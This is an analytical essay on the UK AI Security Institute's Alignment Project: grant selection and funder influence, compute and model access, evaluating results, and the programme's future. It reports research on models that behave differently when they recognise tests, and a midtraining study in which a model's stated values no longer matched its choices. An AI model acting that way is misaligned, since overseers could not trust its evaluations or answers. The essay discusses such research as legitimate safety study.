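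Banning everyone with such ties from reviewing would be a poor solution, because alignment is a small field and the people who know enough to judge a proposal have often worked with the applicant, applied for the same grant or taken a job at an AI company. A panel without them might be impartial but unable to spot a bad idea. Grant-makers usually ask reviewers to declare their interests and leave the room for certain decisions, which works well if someone keeps a record that outsiders can see.

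### What a funder can influence

According to City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic*, published at the launch, the project's heavy reliance on corporate partners raised questions about its independence. The article slightly overstated this reliance by counting the charity Schmidt Sciences and the public body UKRI as industry, but OpenAI and Microsoft have since joined.

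The timing supports OpenAI's promise not to influence selection. OpenAI was not yet a funder when the call closed in September 2025, so applicants had no reason to write proposals that would please it. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant, which may add some distance, though OpenAI has not described how much discretion Renaissance has.

Because funders may add their own criteria, a company can choose where its own money goes without interfering in the common process. Suppose the panel ranks the proposals, the other funders pay for the top 48, and OpenAI's money covers twelve of the next 20, all of which are good enough to fund. If the money must go to the next twelve in order, OpenAI has no influence over which proposals it funds. If OpenAI may pick any twelve of the 20, it can leave out a study that might embarrass it without anyone changing a score or pressuring a reviewer.

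OpenAI's statement suggests the first arrangement, and nothing public indicates that OpenAI vetoed a project. UK AISI could remove the doubt by publishing its rule for matching projects with funders, much as the US National Science Foundation spelled out the limits on its philanthropic partners.

UK AISI did publish several useful safeguards. It set the criteria in advance and considered conflicts of interest from the first stage. It also answered applicants' questions in public, so that nobody gained from a private conversation. But its guidance and award announcement leave out the details that an outsider would need to check how well these worked:

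- the names of the panel and board members,
- what counts as a conflict of interest, and what a reviewer with one must do,
- whether anyone stepped aside from a decision,
- the extra criteria that individual funders used.

Reviewers may be franker if applicants can't identify them. A professor, for example, may not want to reject a colleague's proposal under her own name. UK AISI could still publish a single list of reviewers for the whole round, without revealing who reviewed which proposal. It could also publish the number of times someone stepped aside because of a conflict of interest.

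Companies can also influence research without doing anything. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. With so few funders, a researcher who annoys one may struggle to replace the money. She might therefore choose a safe topic without anyone asking her to, and rules about panels would not expose this choice.

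### What medicine's experience suggests

Medical researchers have studied the effects of industry funding for decades, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane systematic review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), is one of the most thorough summaries. It covers 75 papers, each comparing drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors, and pools the results where the papers reported them in a similar way.

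Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, one would expect about 64 of 100 industry-sponsored studies to find the same. The conclusions of industry-sponsored studies also agreed less often with their results.

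The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual measures of quality. They were about as good at assigning patients to treatments at random, and better at hiding from patients and doctors which treatment each patient was getting. The bias therefore probably comes from choices that such measures miss, like comparing a new drug with a weak alternative or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Companies may also run trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, in which case part of the difference isn't bias.

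This effect won't necessarily be the same size in the Alignment Project. A drug company often designs the trial, owns the product and holds the data, while the Alignment Project's grantees propose their own studies and most of the money comes from elsewhere. Many of the projects are also mathematical, and other mathematicians can find an error in a theorem about debate no matter who funded the work.

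It is also less clear which results an AI company would want. A drug company wants trials to show that its drug works. OpenAI might welcome a method that makes its models more reliable and dislike a finding that they behave well only when they recognise a test. But if the same study showed that a competitor's models were worse, OpenAI might be pleased with it. A company that wants customers to trust AI and governments to regulate it lightly has a more general interest in findings that alignment is a manageable problem.

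Careful methods don't protect against a biased choice of question, and that lesson does carry over to the Alignment Project. The risk is greatest in work that tests real products, such as the Canadian project on rare failures or the German one on test awareness. In theoretical work, a funder's preferences would mainly affect which theorems people try to prove.

Without publishing any rejected proposal, an auditor could test whether corporate backers' interests affected which projects were selected. UK AISI would give her the 101 shortlisted proposals, and she would count those that might embarrass a corporate backer. Suppose there were ten. If backers' interests had no effect, about six of the ten should have won grants, since 60 of the 101 did. If only two had, the probability of a result that low by chance would be about 1%, and UK AISI would need to explain it. If five or six had, critics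 would have much less reason to worry about who funded the programme.

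## Supplying computing power and access to models

The 60 projects need very different amounts of computing power. Bergemann and Morris can do much of their work on incentives with pen and paper, but Silverstein and Ganguli have to train models to find out whether their optimiser works. Some researchers also need to examine a model's internals or retrain it, and the developers of the strongest models rarely let outsiders do either.

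### What the Alignment Project offers

AWS made the largest known contribution of computing power, up to £5 million in credits. John Davies, a managing director at AWS, said at the launch that the credits would let researchers run control experiments and stress-test the safety of AI models, according to the UK government.

The offer grew over the following year. UK AISI's guidance for applicants listed only AWS as a source of computing power. In August 2025 the institute mentioned other providers too, and a year later it also offered API credits on its website, which pay for using a model through its developer's online interface. People who applied in September 2025 therefore couldn't count on API credits when planning their experiments.

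The institute does not name the supplier of the API credits. Anthropic is a likely supplier because it contributes computing resources and mainly sells access to its models. OpenAI also sells access to its models, but its known contribution is in cash. Microsoft sells both cloud computing and access to models, so its unspecified "support" could include either.

UK AISI puts together a package for each project rather than giving every grantee a fixed amount. The package may combine cash, credits and advice, and the funders consider a project's computing needs when they decide what to fund. UK AISI told applicants that they could also request dedicated hardware if they needed it for security or safety reasons and the request was in proportion to the project. For example, a team that trains a model to break into computer systems might want a machine that no other customer uses and that it can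 disconnect from the internet. When it gave this guidance, UK AISI had not yet explained how it would allocate the AWS credits, but it promised details later.

UK AISI did not include Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer at the University of Bristol, in any of these offers. British grantees who want time on it presumably have to apply separately, and grantees in other countries may not be eligible.

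### Four levels of access to a model

The experiments a researcher can do depend on how much of the model its developer lets her touch.

| Access | What she can do | Experiment it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Send prompts and read the answers | Check whether a model behaves differently when it sees signs of a test | She can't see how the model reached an answer |
| Fine-tuning through the developer | Also train a private copy on her own examples, without receiving it | Check whether further training corrects a bad habit | The developer controls the training method and the permitted examples |
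| Open weights | Download the model, inspect it and retrain it in any way | Find and switch off the internal activity behind a behaviour | The strongest models are usually closed |
| A closed model's weights | Do all of this with one of the strongest models | Check whether a method that works on open models also works there | Developers rarely give outsiders this access |

The Tübingen team's research on whether models can tell when they are being tested shows how API access differs from access to the weights. With API access, researchers can give a model the same task twice, adding an obvious sign of a test the second time, and compare the answers. If the answers differ, the model reacts to the sign, but it may also detect the sign without changing its answer. With the weights, researchers can record the model's internal activity, look for a pattern that appears only in tests, and suppress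 that pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Fine-tuning through the developer falls between the two. It may be enough for a study like Linglong Kong's, on whether further training can correct a model that resists it. But researchers who study deception often need to first train a model to deceive, and a developer may reject training examples that teach its model to lie.

Many developers who release a model's weights keep its training data private, so outsiders can see what the model does internally but not which training texts led to it. Control research needs less access. A team building a monitor for an AI agent can often work through an API, since a monitor in real use may also have access only to the agent's messages and actions.

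### What grantees get for closed models

For closed models, UK AISI's published terms promise grantees only API credits, with no weights, special fine-tuning rights or early access to unreleased models. The institute's website advertises "priority access to top models" to recruit its own staff, so the offer doesn't cover grantees, who work for universities, non-profits and companies. Grantees may benefit a little through their research sponsors. A sponsor who has tested a new model could warn a grantee that her experiment will soon be out of date, although confidentiality terms would probably limit what he could tell her.

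Developers have a good reason to keep their weights private, because anyone who steals a copy can train away the model's safeguards. Sending a model to 60 research groups would create 60 more places to steal it from. But a developer could let visiting researchers run their tools on its servers and take away only the measurements. This would allow most of the experiments in the last row of the table without giving out copies of the model.

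OpenAI argued that companies are well placed to work on the newest models, and added that such work is "often difficult for independent researchers to explore". OpenAI is partly responsible for this difficulty because it decides who may use its models and how.

### What an average share of the credits buys

If UK AISI divided £5 million in credits equally among 60 projects, each would get about £83,000. How much computing this buys depends on the hourly price of a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI calculations. AWS's prices vary with the chip, the region and the length of the contract. *AI Grant Budget Templates*, from the grant-writing website Granted AI, includes a sample budget that prices an Nvidia H100, a common chip for training models, at $3.50 an hour. This figure allows a rough estimate, but AWS may charge more.

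The £83,000 in credits is worth about $112,000 at $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by the two published figures for OpenAI's grant, and buys roughly 32,000 GPU-hours. That would keep a server with eight H100s running for five and a half months. If AWS charged twice as much, the credits would buy 16,000 hours, four times the 4,000 hours that Granted AI budgets for the first year of a mid-scale AI project.

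A standard rule of thumb is that training a model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* calculations, where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, or 40% of its maximum, so 32,000 H100 hours provide about 4.6 × 10²² calculations for training.

This is just enough to train a model with 7 billion weights from scratch on a trillion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10²² operations. The model would be poor for its size, because developers now often train such models on ten times as much text. Almost no money would be left to try again if something went wrong.

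Fine-tuning is far cheaper because the model has already learned language. Retraining every weight of a 27-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens should take about 11 GPU-hours, or $40. At this scale, memory is a tighter limit than money. During training, the GPUs have to hold each weight and several other numbers for it, usually about 16 bytes per weight in total. The 27-billion-weight model needs around 430 gigabytes, which fits into the 640 gigabytes of a server with eight H100s. A model with 110 billion weights needs about 1,760 gigabytes, or three such servers, unless the researchers use memory-saving methods.

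If 20 projects split the credits equally, each would get £250,000, or about 96,000 GPU-hours, which is not enough to train a model close to the strongest ones. An equal split would also be inefficient, because a theorist could leave most of their share unused.

### The computing behind one funded paper

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is an example of research funded by the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. It is about midtraining, in which developers take a model that has learned language but can't yet chat, and train it further on documents about how it should behave. They hope the model will then behave that way in situations that its later training doesn't cover. In the team's experiments, the effect often disappeared after that later training.

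The experiments needed open weights, because the team had to start from models at this early stage and retrain all their weights. The three main models were versions of Google's Gemma with 12 billion and 27 billion weights, and GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with 110 billion. The team also tried a 4-billion-weight Gemma. It trained the models on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of invented documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. This text came from the training data of OLMo 3, whose developers published their data as well as the model.

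Closed models helped to prepare the experiments, a kind of work that API credits suit well. Claude Fable 5 wrote 100 templates for the tasks set in an imaginary world of trading ships, and GPT-5.6 translated solutions to programming problems into an invented version of Python.

In one set of experiments, Baines and colleagues used open weights to get a model that could reason step by step without the expense of training one. They midtrained an early version of a Gemma model, calculated how much each weight had changed, and added these changes to the finished version, which Google had already taught to reason. This method requires direct access to the weights, which an API does not provide.

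The table compares some of the jobs with an average share of the credits.

| Job | GPU-hours | Runs that 32,000 hours would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Midtrain GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents, then teach it to chat | About 100 | About 330 |
| The same with 1 billion tokens | About 420 | About 75 |
| Train a 31-billion-weight Gemma model by letting it write programs and rewarding those that work | 660–700 | About 47 |
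| Train a 7-billion-weight model from scratch on a trillion tokens (not in the paper) | About 29,000 | 1 |

The GLM figures are estimates from the rule of thumb. GLM-4.5-Air uses only 12 billion of its weights for each token, which reduces the number of calculations, but it's harder to keep GPUs busy with a model of this type, so the estimates assume 10% of the chips' maximum speed. The Gemma figure comes from the team's own timings of 64 steps, which took 77 to 82 minutes each on eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. This job took longer because the model had to produce its own training material. It made 8,192 attempts at programming problems, which took about five minutes of GPU time each on average, and it could run and revise its code up to 16 times per attempt.

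An average share would be enough to run any one of the paper's jobs many times. Yet Baines and colleagues say that time and computing costs kept them to a single run of most experiments. This is a weakness, because chance affects training and a second run might give a different result. Much of the cost came from the number of combinations. The ship experiments alone covered 14 combinations of model and amount of text, most in three versions. The team then fine-tuned these models in several ways and tested the results.

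Failed experiments also use up computing power. An early version of the ship experiment wasted GPU-hours because the team hadn't first tried it on a finished chat model, which would have shown, using little compute, whether a model could learn the task at all. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes contingency costs, so a grantee can't set aside money for such mistakes and would do better to list small pilot runs in her budget from the start.

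### Dependence on one supplier

One objection to paying in credits is that they tie researchers to AWS. A team that has moved its data and software there, and learned to use the system, has a reason to stay when the credits run out. AWS then gains a customer paying the normal price.

This tie is fairly loose for most experiments. Much of the software that Baines and colleagues used is free and works on GPUs from other suppliers. Grantees can also spend part of their cash on a different cloud provider if the project needs it and the cost is proportionate to the project's length.

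Applicants can also buy their own computers, but the rules discourage it. The project must account for more than half of a machine's use, and UK AISI tells applicants to subtract the machine's expected value at the end of the project from the cost they claim. If a university buys a server for £40,000 and could sell it for £25,000 six months later, the grant covers only £15,000. Renting makes more sense for a short project, but it leaves the university with no hardware for the next one.

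Researchers who study closed models depend on the developer much more than those who study open models. If the developer changes or withdraws a model, nobody can repeat their experiments. Their prompts also pass through the developer's servers, so the developer could in principle see a new safety test before publication and train its model to pass. A team that has downloaded an open model can keep it indefinitely and test it in private.

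### Whether the results carry over to stronger models

A more serious problem is that alignment research is meant to help with the most capable systems, but most grantees can only retrain smaller or older ones. In the midtraining paper, no amount of text had an effect on the smallest model. A team that could train only that model would have concluded that midtraining does nothing, even though it clearly changed the behaviour of the larger models.

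The size of an effect can also depend on the model. One test used rules that appeared in the midtraining documents but not in the later examples. Midtraining increased how often the model followed these rules by 11 percentage points in the 27-billion-weight Gemma and by 34 points in GLM-4.5-Air. Other results were more consistent. For example, midtraining was easy to undo in all three of the larger models in the ship experiments. A result that holds from 12 billion to 110 billion weights is more likely to hold in larger models, but three models from two families are limited evidence.

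The models that Baines and colleagues trained differ from commercial models in training as well as size. To save money, they taught most of their models to chat using a tenth of the tokens that OLMo 3's developers used for its later training, and left out the final stages of that training. They also expect leading developers to have better midtraining methods than the published ones. The paper cites researchers at Anthropic who found that the effects of midtraining could last through later training, and researchers at OpenAI who found that they tended to disappear. Outsiders can't easily work out why these results differ, because developers don't always publish their data and training methods.

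Theorists need little computing power or access to models. A proof about debate needs no GPUs, and it holds for a model of any size that meets its assumptions. The programme's emphasis on theory therefore reduces the need for computing, but researchers still have to run experiments to check whether real models meet those assumptions.

Another reply is that the best open models now trail the best closed ones by only months, so experiments on them help researchers understand systems that were recently the strongest available. This is a good reason to study open models, but grantees often use older or smaller ones. GLM-4.5-Air came out in mid-2025, over a year before the midtraining paper, and was the smaller of the two GLM-4.5 models. A newer and larger model would have needed more memory and more money. Grantees therefore trail the best closed models by the gap between open and closed models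 plus the gap between the best open model and the one they can afford to retrain.

Even a few months can matter if a behaviour appears only above a certain level of ability. Researchers can't learn how to stop a model from recognising tests by studying one that never recognises them. They can train a weaker model to imitate the behaviour, but an imitation may be easier to remove than the real thing.

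The developers in the coalition could help by repeating the most important experiments on their own models. Suppose ten of the 60 projects find something on an open model that is worth checking on a closed one, and each check takes 10,000 GPU-hours because the closed model is so much larger. At $3.50 an hour, the ten checks would cost $350,000, less than 5% of OpenAI's grant. Each developer would be testing its own product, so it should promise beforehand to publish the result, whatever it is. For experiments that need only prompts and answers, UK AISI could run the checks itself using its priority access.

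## Judging the results and keeping the programme going

UK AISI announced the first 60 grants in February 2026 and had recommended that projects last up to two years, so many grantees were probably still working on their projects that October. By then the institute had said that a second round was unlikely in 2026, and some of the programme's designers had left to found an alignment organisation in California.

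### What grantees have to report

During a project, grantees report on milestones and on financial and other measures they agreed with the funders at the start. At the end, they write a final report on the outcomes and main findings, using a template from the UK AI Security Institute, and add any impact assessment the funders ask for. Papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes count as deliverables.

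Milestone reports show funders whether a team did the work it promised, but not whether the work was worth doing. If a team promises a dataset of 500 debates by June and delivers it on time, its reports will look perfect even if nobody uses the dataset. Another team might promise a proof, discover in the third month that the statement is false, and write up a counterexample. That team would miss its milestone, but it may have saved other researchers years of effort.

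The research sponsors who follow the projects also have a reason to judge them generously. They were kept off the selection panel because of their attachment to their own applicants, and that attachment could bias their assessment of a project's progress. Having someone else read the final reports would be an easy precaution.

### An early result on midtraining

The midtraining study by Baines and colleagues is an early publication that credits the Alignment Project. It tests whether training a model on documents about how it should behave gives it motives that survive later training.

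In the main experiments, the model plays a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some models were trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter, a set of rules for sharing out work fairly that never mentions cost. Others were trained on documents about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. Suppose two crews are skilled enough for a voyage. One has sailed twice this year and asks for 150 coins, and the other has sailed nine times and asks for 100. Under the charter, the voyage goes to the crew that has had less work, but a clerk who wants to save money picks the cheaper one.

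Baines and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the charter's choice. These examples teach the job without showing which motive is right. In a second version, they changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour the motive opposite to the one in the model's documents. Finally, they tested the models on voyages where the two motives led to different choices. The table gives the results for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, after 190 million tokens of documents.

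| Motive in the documents | Followed it after examples that fit both motives | Followed it after 2% of examples favoured the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Choose the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

The drop is less strange given that only the 164 changed examples in the fine-tuning favoured one motive over the other. The other 8,028 fit both equally well. But a real developer's training data surely contain some examples that reward the wrong thing, such as a flattering answer that a tired rater preferred to an honest one. If a few of these can outweigh a huge number of documents about honesty, the documents offer little protection.

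A developer who checked the models' values by asking about them would have missed the change. In conversation, the model that had switched to cheap crews was about as accurate on the charter as the model that still followed it, and about as likely to state a preference for rules over profit. But the model that had seen the conflicting examples followed the charter less often as the charter's crew became more expensive, while the other model's choices hardly changed.

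The effect of the charter documents also depended on the type of later training. In a newer Gemma model that answered without reasoning first, they raised charter-following by 34% when the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples, but by only 8% when they trained it with rewards. When the model reasoned in writing, it often considered ideas from the charter, and sometimes quoted it word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

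The fine-tuning examples left out two of the charter's seven rules, and midtraining only partly made up for this. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two rules 53% of the time, up from 19% without the charter documents, and the 27-billion-weight Gemma followed them 37% of the time, up from 26%. When the researchers replaced the documents that showed clerks applying the two rules with documents that only described the rules, the improvement shrank in both models. This result is discouraging because developers hope that midtraining will cover behaviour they can't demonstrate. In a separate experiment with an invented version of Python, the models used the undemonstrated rules less and less as fine-tuning went on.

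Baines and colleagues conclude that the public evidence is too weak to justify confidence that midtraining can solve the main difficulties in aligning powerful systems. They still see some use in it, since it helped when later training encouraged the same behaviour. Assigning crews is much simpler than the work people give to real AI agents, and most of the results come from single training runs.

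This is a good use of public money, because developers are investing in midtraining and have more reason to publish successes than failures. However, OpenAI's researchers had already published discouraging results in March 2026, so some of the discouraging findings would have been public without the grant.

### Counting papers

Counting papers would give a useful study the same weight as one that nobody needed. It would also favour subjects in which researchers publish quickly. A machine learning team can publish several papers a year, while an economist may spend three years getting one article into a journal. If UK AISI chose its next grantees by papers per pound, it would move money away from theory, whatever the theorists had found.

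Papers are also becoming easier to produce. Baines and colleagues used AI, under supervision, to develop ideas, run experiments and draft parts of their paper, mostly the appendices. As more researchers do this, the number of alignment papers could double without people learning anything more about alignment.

Citations show whether other researchers noticed a paper, but not whether it is right. The first version of the prover-estimator debate paper had an error in its main theorem that went uncorrected for about a year. An evaluator who counted the paper in early 2026 would have credited its authors with a proof they did not yet have.

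A better but slower method is to have experts read a sample of the papers without knowing who funded each one. They could say whether each paper changed what they would work on or what they would advise a developer to do. A convincing negative result would do well on this test. However, alignment is a small field, so many of the experts would recognise the authors' work.

### Adoption by developers

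If a funded project leads an AI developer to change its practices, the project has probably mattered. When UK AISI began its work on control, for example, no developer had control defences in place, so researchers had to build imitations and attack those. By the time Irving wrote *Reflections on AISI*, OpenAI and Anthropic had both deployed monitors that review what their AI systems do. Irving welcomed this but did not claim that UK AISI had caused it. Redwood Research and the companies' own teams had worked on the same ideas, and nobody can divide the credit precisely.

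Adoption also doesn't prove that a method works. Midtraining became a prominent technique despite limited public evidence for it, which is why Baines and colleagues tested it. Companies may adopt a method because it is cheap and fits easily into their existing training, and not use a better one because it would slow down a release.

Some of the most useful effects leave nothing for an evaluator to count. If a developer reads the midtraining study and decides not to rely on midtraining alone, the decision produces no new product or feature, and the developer may never mention it to anyone.

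Theoretical projects are even harder to judge this way. For example, a company can't install Ben Van Roy's planned mathematical model of misalignment the way it installs a monitor. The model might help the company recognise a dangerous training run years later, but by then few people would connect that with a grant from 2026.

### People who stay in the field

The Alignment Project set out to attract experts from other subjects, so one measure of success is how many of them still work on alignment after their grants end. Counting everyone the grants pay for would overstate that number. Suppose a grant pays for three people: a former banker who wants to make a career in AI safety, a researcher from another alignment group, and an economist who will go back to studying auctions. Only the former banker is a lasting addition to the field.

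The terms of the grants make it harder for newcomers to stay in the field. The UK AI Security Institute allows grantees to pay doctoral students who work on the project, but not to fund a full four-year PhD. A postdoctoral researcher who started a one-year contract in April 2026 will probably have to look for her next job around the end of the year, before she has published much. If the only openings are outside alignment, the field will lose a researcher the programme trained.

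Researchers who move to AI companies are hard to classify. A grantee who joins OpenAI's safety team still works on alignment but no longer does independent research. Whether that counts as a success depends on where the funder thinks good work can happen. Irving changed his mind about this. When he left DeepMind for UK AISI, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to see was better suited to companies, which have closer access to the newest models. He later called this "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI* and blamed it partly on having worked in such companies for so long.

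### What would have happened anyway

None of these measures shows what the researchers would have done without the money. For example, the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving both funded the midtraining study. If Coefficient Giving would otherwise have paid the whole cost, the Alignment Project's contribution only left Coefficient Giving with more money for something else.

UK AISI has an unusually good way to estimate how much of the research it funded would have happened anyway, because it turned down 41 of the 101 proposals on its shortlist. Irving had described about 100 of the applications as very promising, so the rejected proposals were probably not much worse than the successful ones. In 2028 the institute could ask those 41 applicants what they did next. If 20 of them found other money and did roughly the same research, about half of the 60 funded projects might have gone ahead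 without the programme, which would have added closer to 30.

This estimate would probably overstate the programme's effect. The best applicants are the most likely both to win grants and to find money elsewhere, so more than half of the funded projects might have gone ahead without them. The groups are also small. If 30 of the 60 funded teams and 12 of the 41 rejected ones produced something useful, a gap that large could still arise by chance about one time in twenty. But even a rough estimate would be better than relying on applicants' assurances that they needed the money.

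### How much anyone can tell after eight months

The shortest projects may already be over. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funds directly, so one that began in March 2026 could have ended by September. But the Canadian grants run until early 2027, with a possible second year, and the Tübingen researchers have until about early 2028. Write-up and peer review can take another year.

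Theoretical work takes longer to judge. Seven years passed between the original proposal for AI safety via debate and the first partial solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments. If one of the 60 projects has started equally important work, its value may not be clear until the 2030s.

Even a complete record of the first round would provide little evidence of how well UK AISI chose its projects. If each of the 60 projects has a 2% chance of a major breakthrough, the chance that none succeeds is 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30%. If each has a 5% chance, the chance that none succeeds is still about 5%. Whether or not a single round produces a breakthrough could therefore be a matter of luck. To tell skill from luck, a funder needs comparable records from several rounds.

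### The second round that did not open

On 20 February 2026, the UK government announced that a second round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute gave the same schedule in its award announcement and cited the response to the first round as a reason for optimism. In March, it still expected to reopen applications then.

By 13 August, the project's website carried a notice that the AI Security Institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute gave no reason in the notice, but said it expected to run further academic grant programmes and told researchers to check its grants page.

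At the end of May, the AI Security Institute's grants page listed only the Challenge Fund and the Systemic Safety Grants, with no call for alignment research. It still invited people to a webinar on Thursday 12 June, a date that fell in 2025. The £120 million that the government promised the institute in October 2026 might pay for some new grants. If these are only for academics, non-profits like LawZero may not be able to apply.

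When a promised round doesn't open, applicants can lose the time they spent preparing for it. UK AISI had told about 740 unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and try again. If 200 of them each spent five days revising in the spring, they lost 1,000 working days in total. People from other fields may also trust the next announcement less. An economist who can rely on a yearly deadline at her national research council has little reason to plan her work around a fund that may not return.

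Current grantees can also ask the Alignment Project for more money if they provide a reason, a budget and an assessment of the likely impact, but the institute does not guarantee extra funding.

### Irving's departure and the founding of Resolution

Irving announced in May 2026 that he was leaving UK AISI. He had signed up as a research director in December 2023, started work in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* he said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start an alignment research non-profit. He called the institute his favourite job so far, so his departure is not evidence of problems there.

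In June he launched the non-profit as Sequent, with two members of UK AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and four people from Timaeus. Timaeus is a research group that studies alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. More researchers from both organisations joined them. Two weeks after the launch, the non-profit changed its name to Resolution because a start-up working on formal verification was already using Sequent. Resolution wants to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

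In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Of this, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well the organisation recruits and how much computing power it needs. At $1.34 to the pound, the firm part is about three times the size of the Alignment Project's first round.

| | Alignment Project, first round | Resolution's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £27 million (about $36 million) | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions |
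| Funders | 16 named backers | Coefficient Giving |
| Recipients | 60 projects in eight countries | One organisation, with a small budget for grants to others |
| Time taken | Over five months from the first deadline to the announcement | Six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation |

The six weeks show how fast a single funder can move, but the comparison is a little unfair to UK AISI. Coefficient Giving had one applicant, led by a well-known researcher, while UK AISI had more than 800 and was still raising money.

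The grant also means that more alignment research would happen without public funding. Its firm part is nine times the roughly $12 million that Coefficient Giving spent on technical alignment and oversight work in 2024, by Transformer's estimate. Resolution also expects large donations to the field from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. If this money arrives, governments will find it harder to argue that good alignment research would go unfunded without them, though the argument will still hold for researchers whom American donors overlook.

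Resolution's own grants are unlikely to replace the missing second round. It has not said how much it will give away, and it plans to spend the money on shared tools as well as other people's research. If it gave away 5% of the $108 million in firm funding, that would pay for about nine projects of the Alignment Project's average size.

Resolution also needs different people. It wants experienced researchers and does not currently plan to hire those who need a lot of mentoring. It admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced staff at other organisations and reduce opportunities for people early in their careers. It pays much more than universities and non-profits usually do, so some Alignment Project grantees may be tempted to join. If a project's lead researcher joined, her university's grant agreement could end, as it would if she moved to another university.

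Resolution depends for now on one donor, Coefficient Giving, and would be in serious trouble if that donor lost interest. The Alignment Project had several backers, so if one of the smaller ones had withdrawn, the others could have carried on. Resolution hopes to find a mixture of funders once it has results to show.

### What leaves with the founders

The first-round grants don't depend on who works at UK AISI, because the contracts are between the funders and the researchers' employers. But the research sponsors are hard to replace. According to the project's website, grantees could still get help from the institute's alignment team in August, but the team had lost at least two members and probably more. If ten sponsors each followed six projects and three sponsors left, eighteen projects would get a new sponsor who hadn't spent weeks discussing the proposal and might not know the subject.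 A new sponsor might at least judge the results more impartially, having never argued for the project.

The institute could also lose the reasons behind its past decisions. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, so the reasons for a rejection exist only in internal notes and reviewers' memories. If the notes lack detail, a new team that receives a revised version of an old proposal may have to assess it from the beginning.

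New leaders may also want a different agenda, such as interpretability or control instead of debate. A complexity theorist who moved into alignment because UK AISI wanted proofs about debate could then find, halfway through her project, that nobody at the institute still wants those proofs.

Donors may also have trusted Irving personally. Some of the £12 million that followed his public appeal might have come anyway, but a less well-known successor would probably have to work harder to raise as much.

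Irving wrote that he would continue to advise UK AISI and was happy to talk to people who might want his old job. He can explain why the team chose certain problems, introduce his successor to donors, and help interpret results that are hard for outsiders to judge. He did not say how much time he would give or whether the role would include the Alignment Project, and an occasional adviser can't replace the monthly calls with 60 teams.

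Irving's new job also creates a conflict of interest. Resolution recruits from the same small group of researchers as the Alignment Project's grantees, might apply for British grants, and will make its own. One of the midtraining study's six authors already works there. UK AISI could reasonably ask Irving about decisions he made as chief scientist, but it should not involve him in choosing new grantees or formally judging the projects he helped to select.

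## What shared grants can and cannot do in place of a joint laboratory

Irving and his colleagues went from running a fund with 60 grantees to building one large organisation. Some people want governments to go further and build a joint laboratory with its own staff and computers. Such a laboratory could do things that the Alignment Project left to its funders and grantees. The best-known proposal with a cost estimate would cost about a thousand times as much as the Alignment Project.

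### What a joint laboratory would cost

Many proposals for a "CERN for AI" leave the hard questions open. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, admits that his own definition doesn't specify which countries would take part, what companies would get for joining or who would make the decisions. (Miles Brundage is a former head of policy research at OpenAI.)

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has answered more of these questions than most. In 2024 Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, estimated that a European laboratory would cost €31.5 billion over three years:

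| Item | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units at €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A markup on the price of the chips |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year each |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
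| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |

(Their stated assumptions give only about €0.9 billion for electricity, but the difference hardly affects the total.)

More than three quarters of the money would go on chips, the connections between them and buildings, because the laboratory would train its own large models. A laboratory that only studied existing models would be far cheaper, but at the same salaries, 50 researchers would still cost €25 million (about £22 million) a year before any spending on computing. That annual cost is four fifths of the Alignment Project's first round.

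The €31.5 billion would also cover more than alignment research, because the laboratory is meant to strengthen Europe's economy and security too. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes reserving at least a quarter of the laboratory's computing and staff spending for foundational research, such as interpretability and systems with mathematically guaranteed limits. The rest could go to building large models, applying them and designing hardware.

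They would open the laboratory to the UK, Switzerland and Canada from the start, alongside EU states. Representatives of the member countries would sit on a board, with votes partly weighted by how much each country pays, and a director would run the laboratory from day to day. In-house teams would do the sensitive work, but the laboratory would still give grants to universities and companies for much of the rest.

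### Function by function

The table compares the Centre for Future Generations' plan with the Alignment Project.

| Function | "CERN for AI" plan | Alignment Project | Did the Alignment Project pool it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Members and partner companies pay into one institution, mostly in advance | Each funder pays for its own grants | Partly |
| Agenda | The members' board sets the strategy, and programme directors pursue it | All funders use UK AISI's list of problems | Yes |
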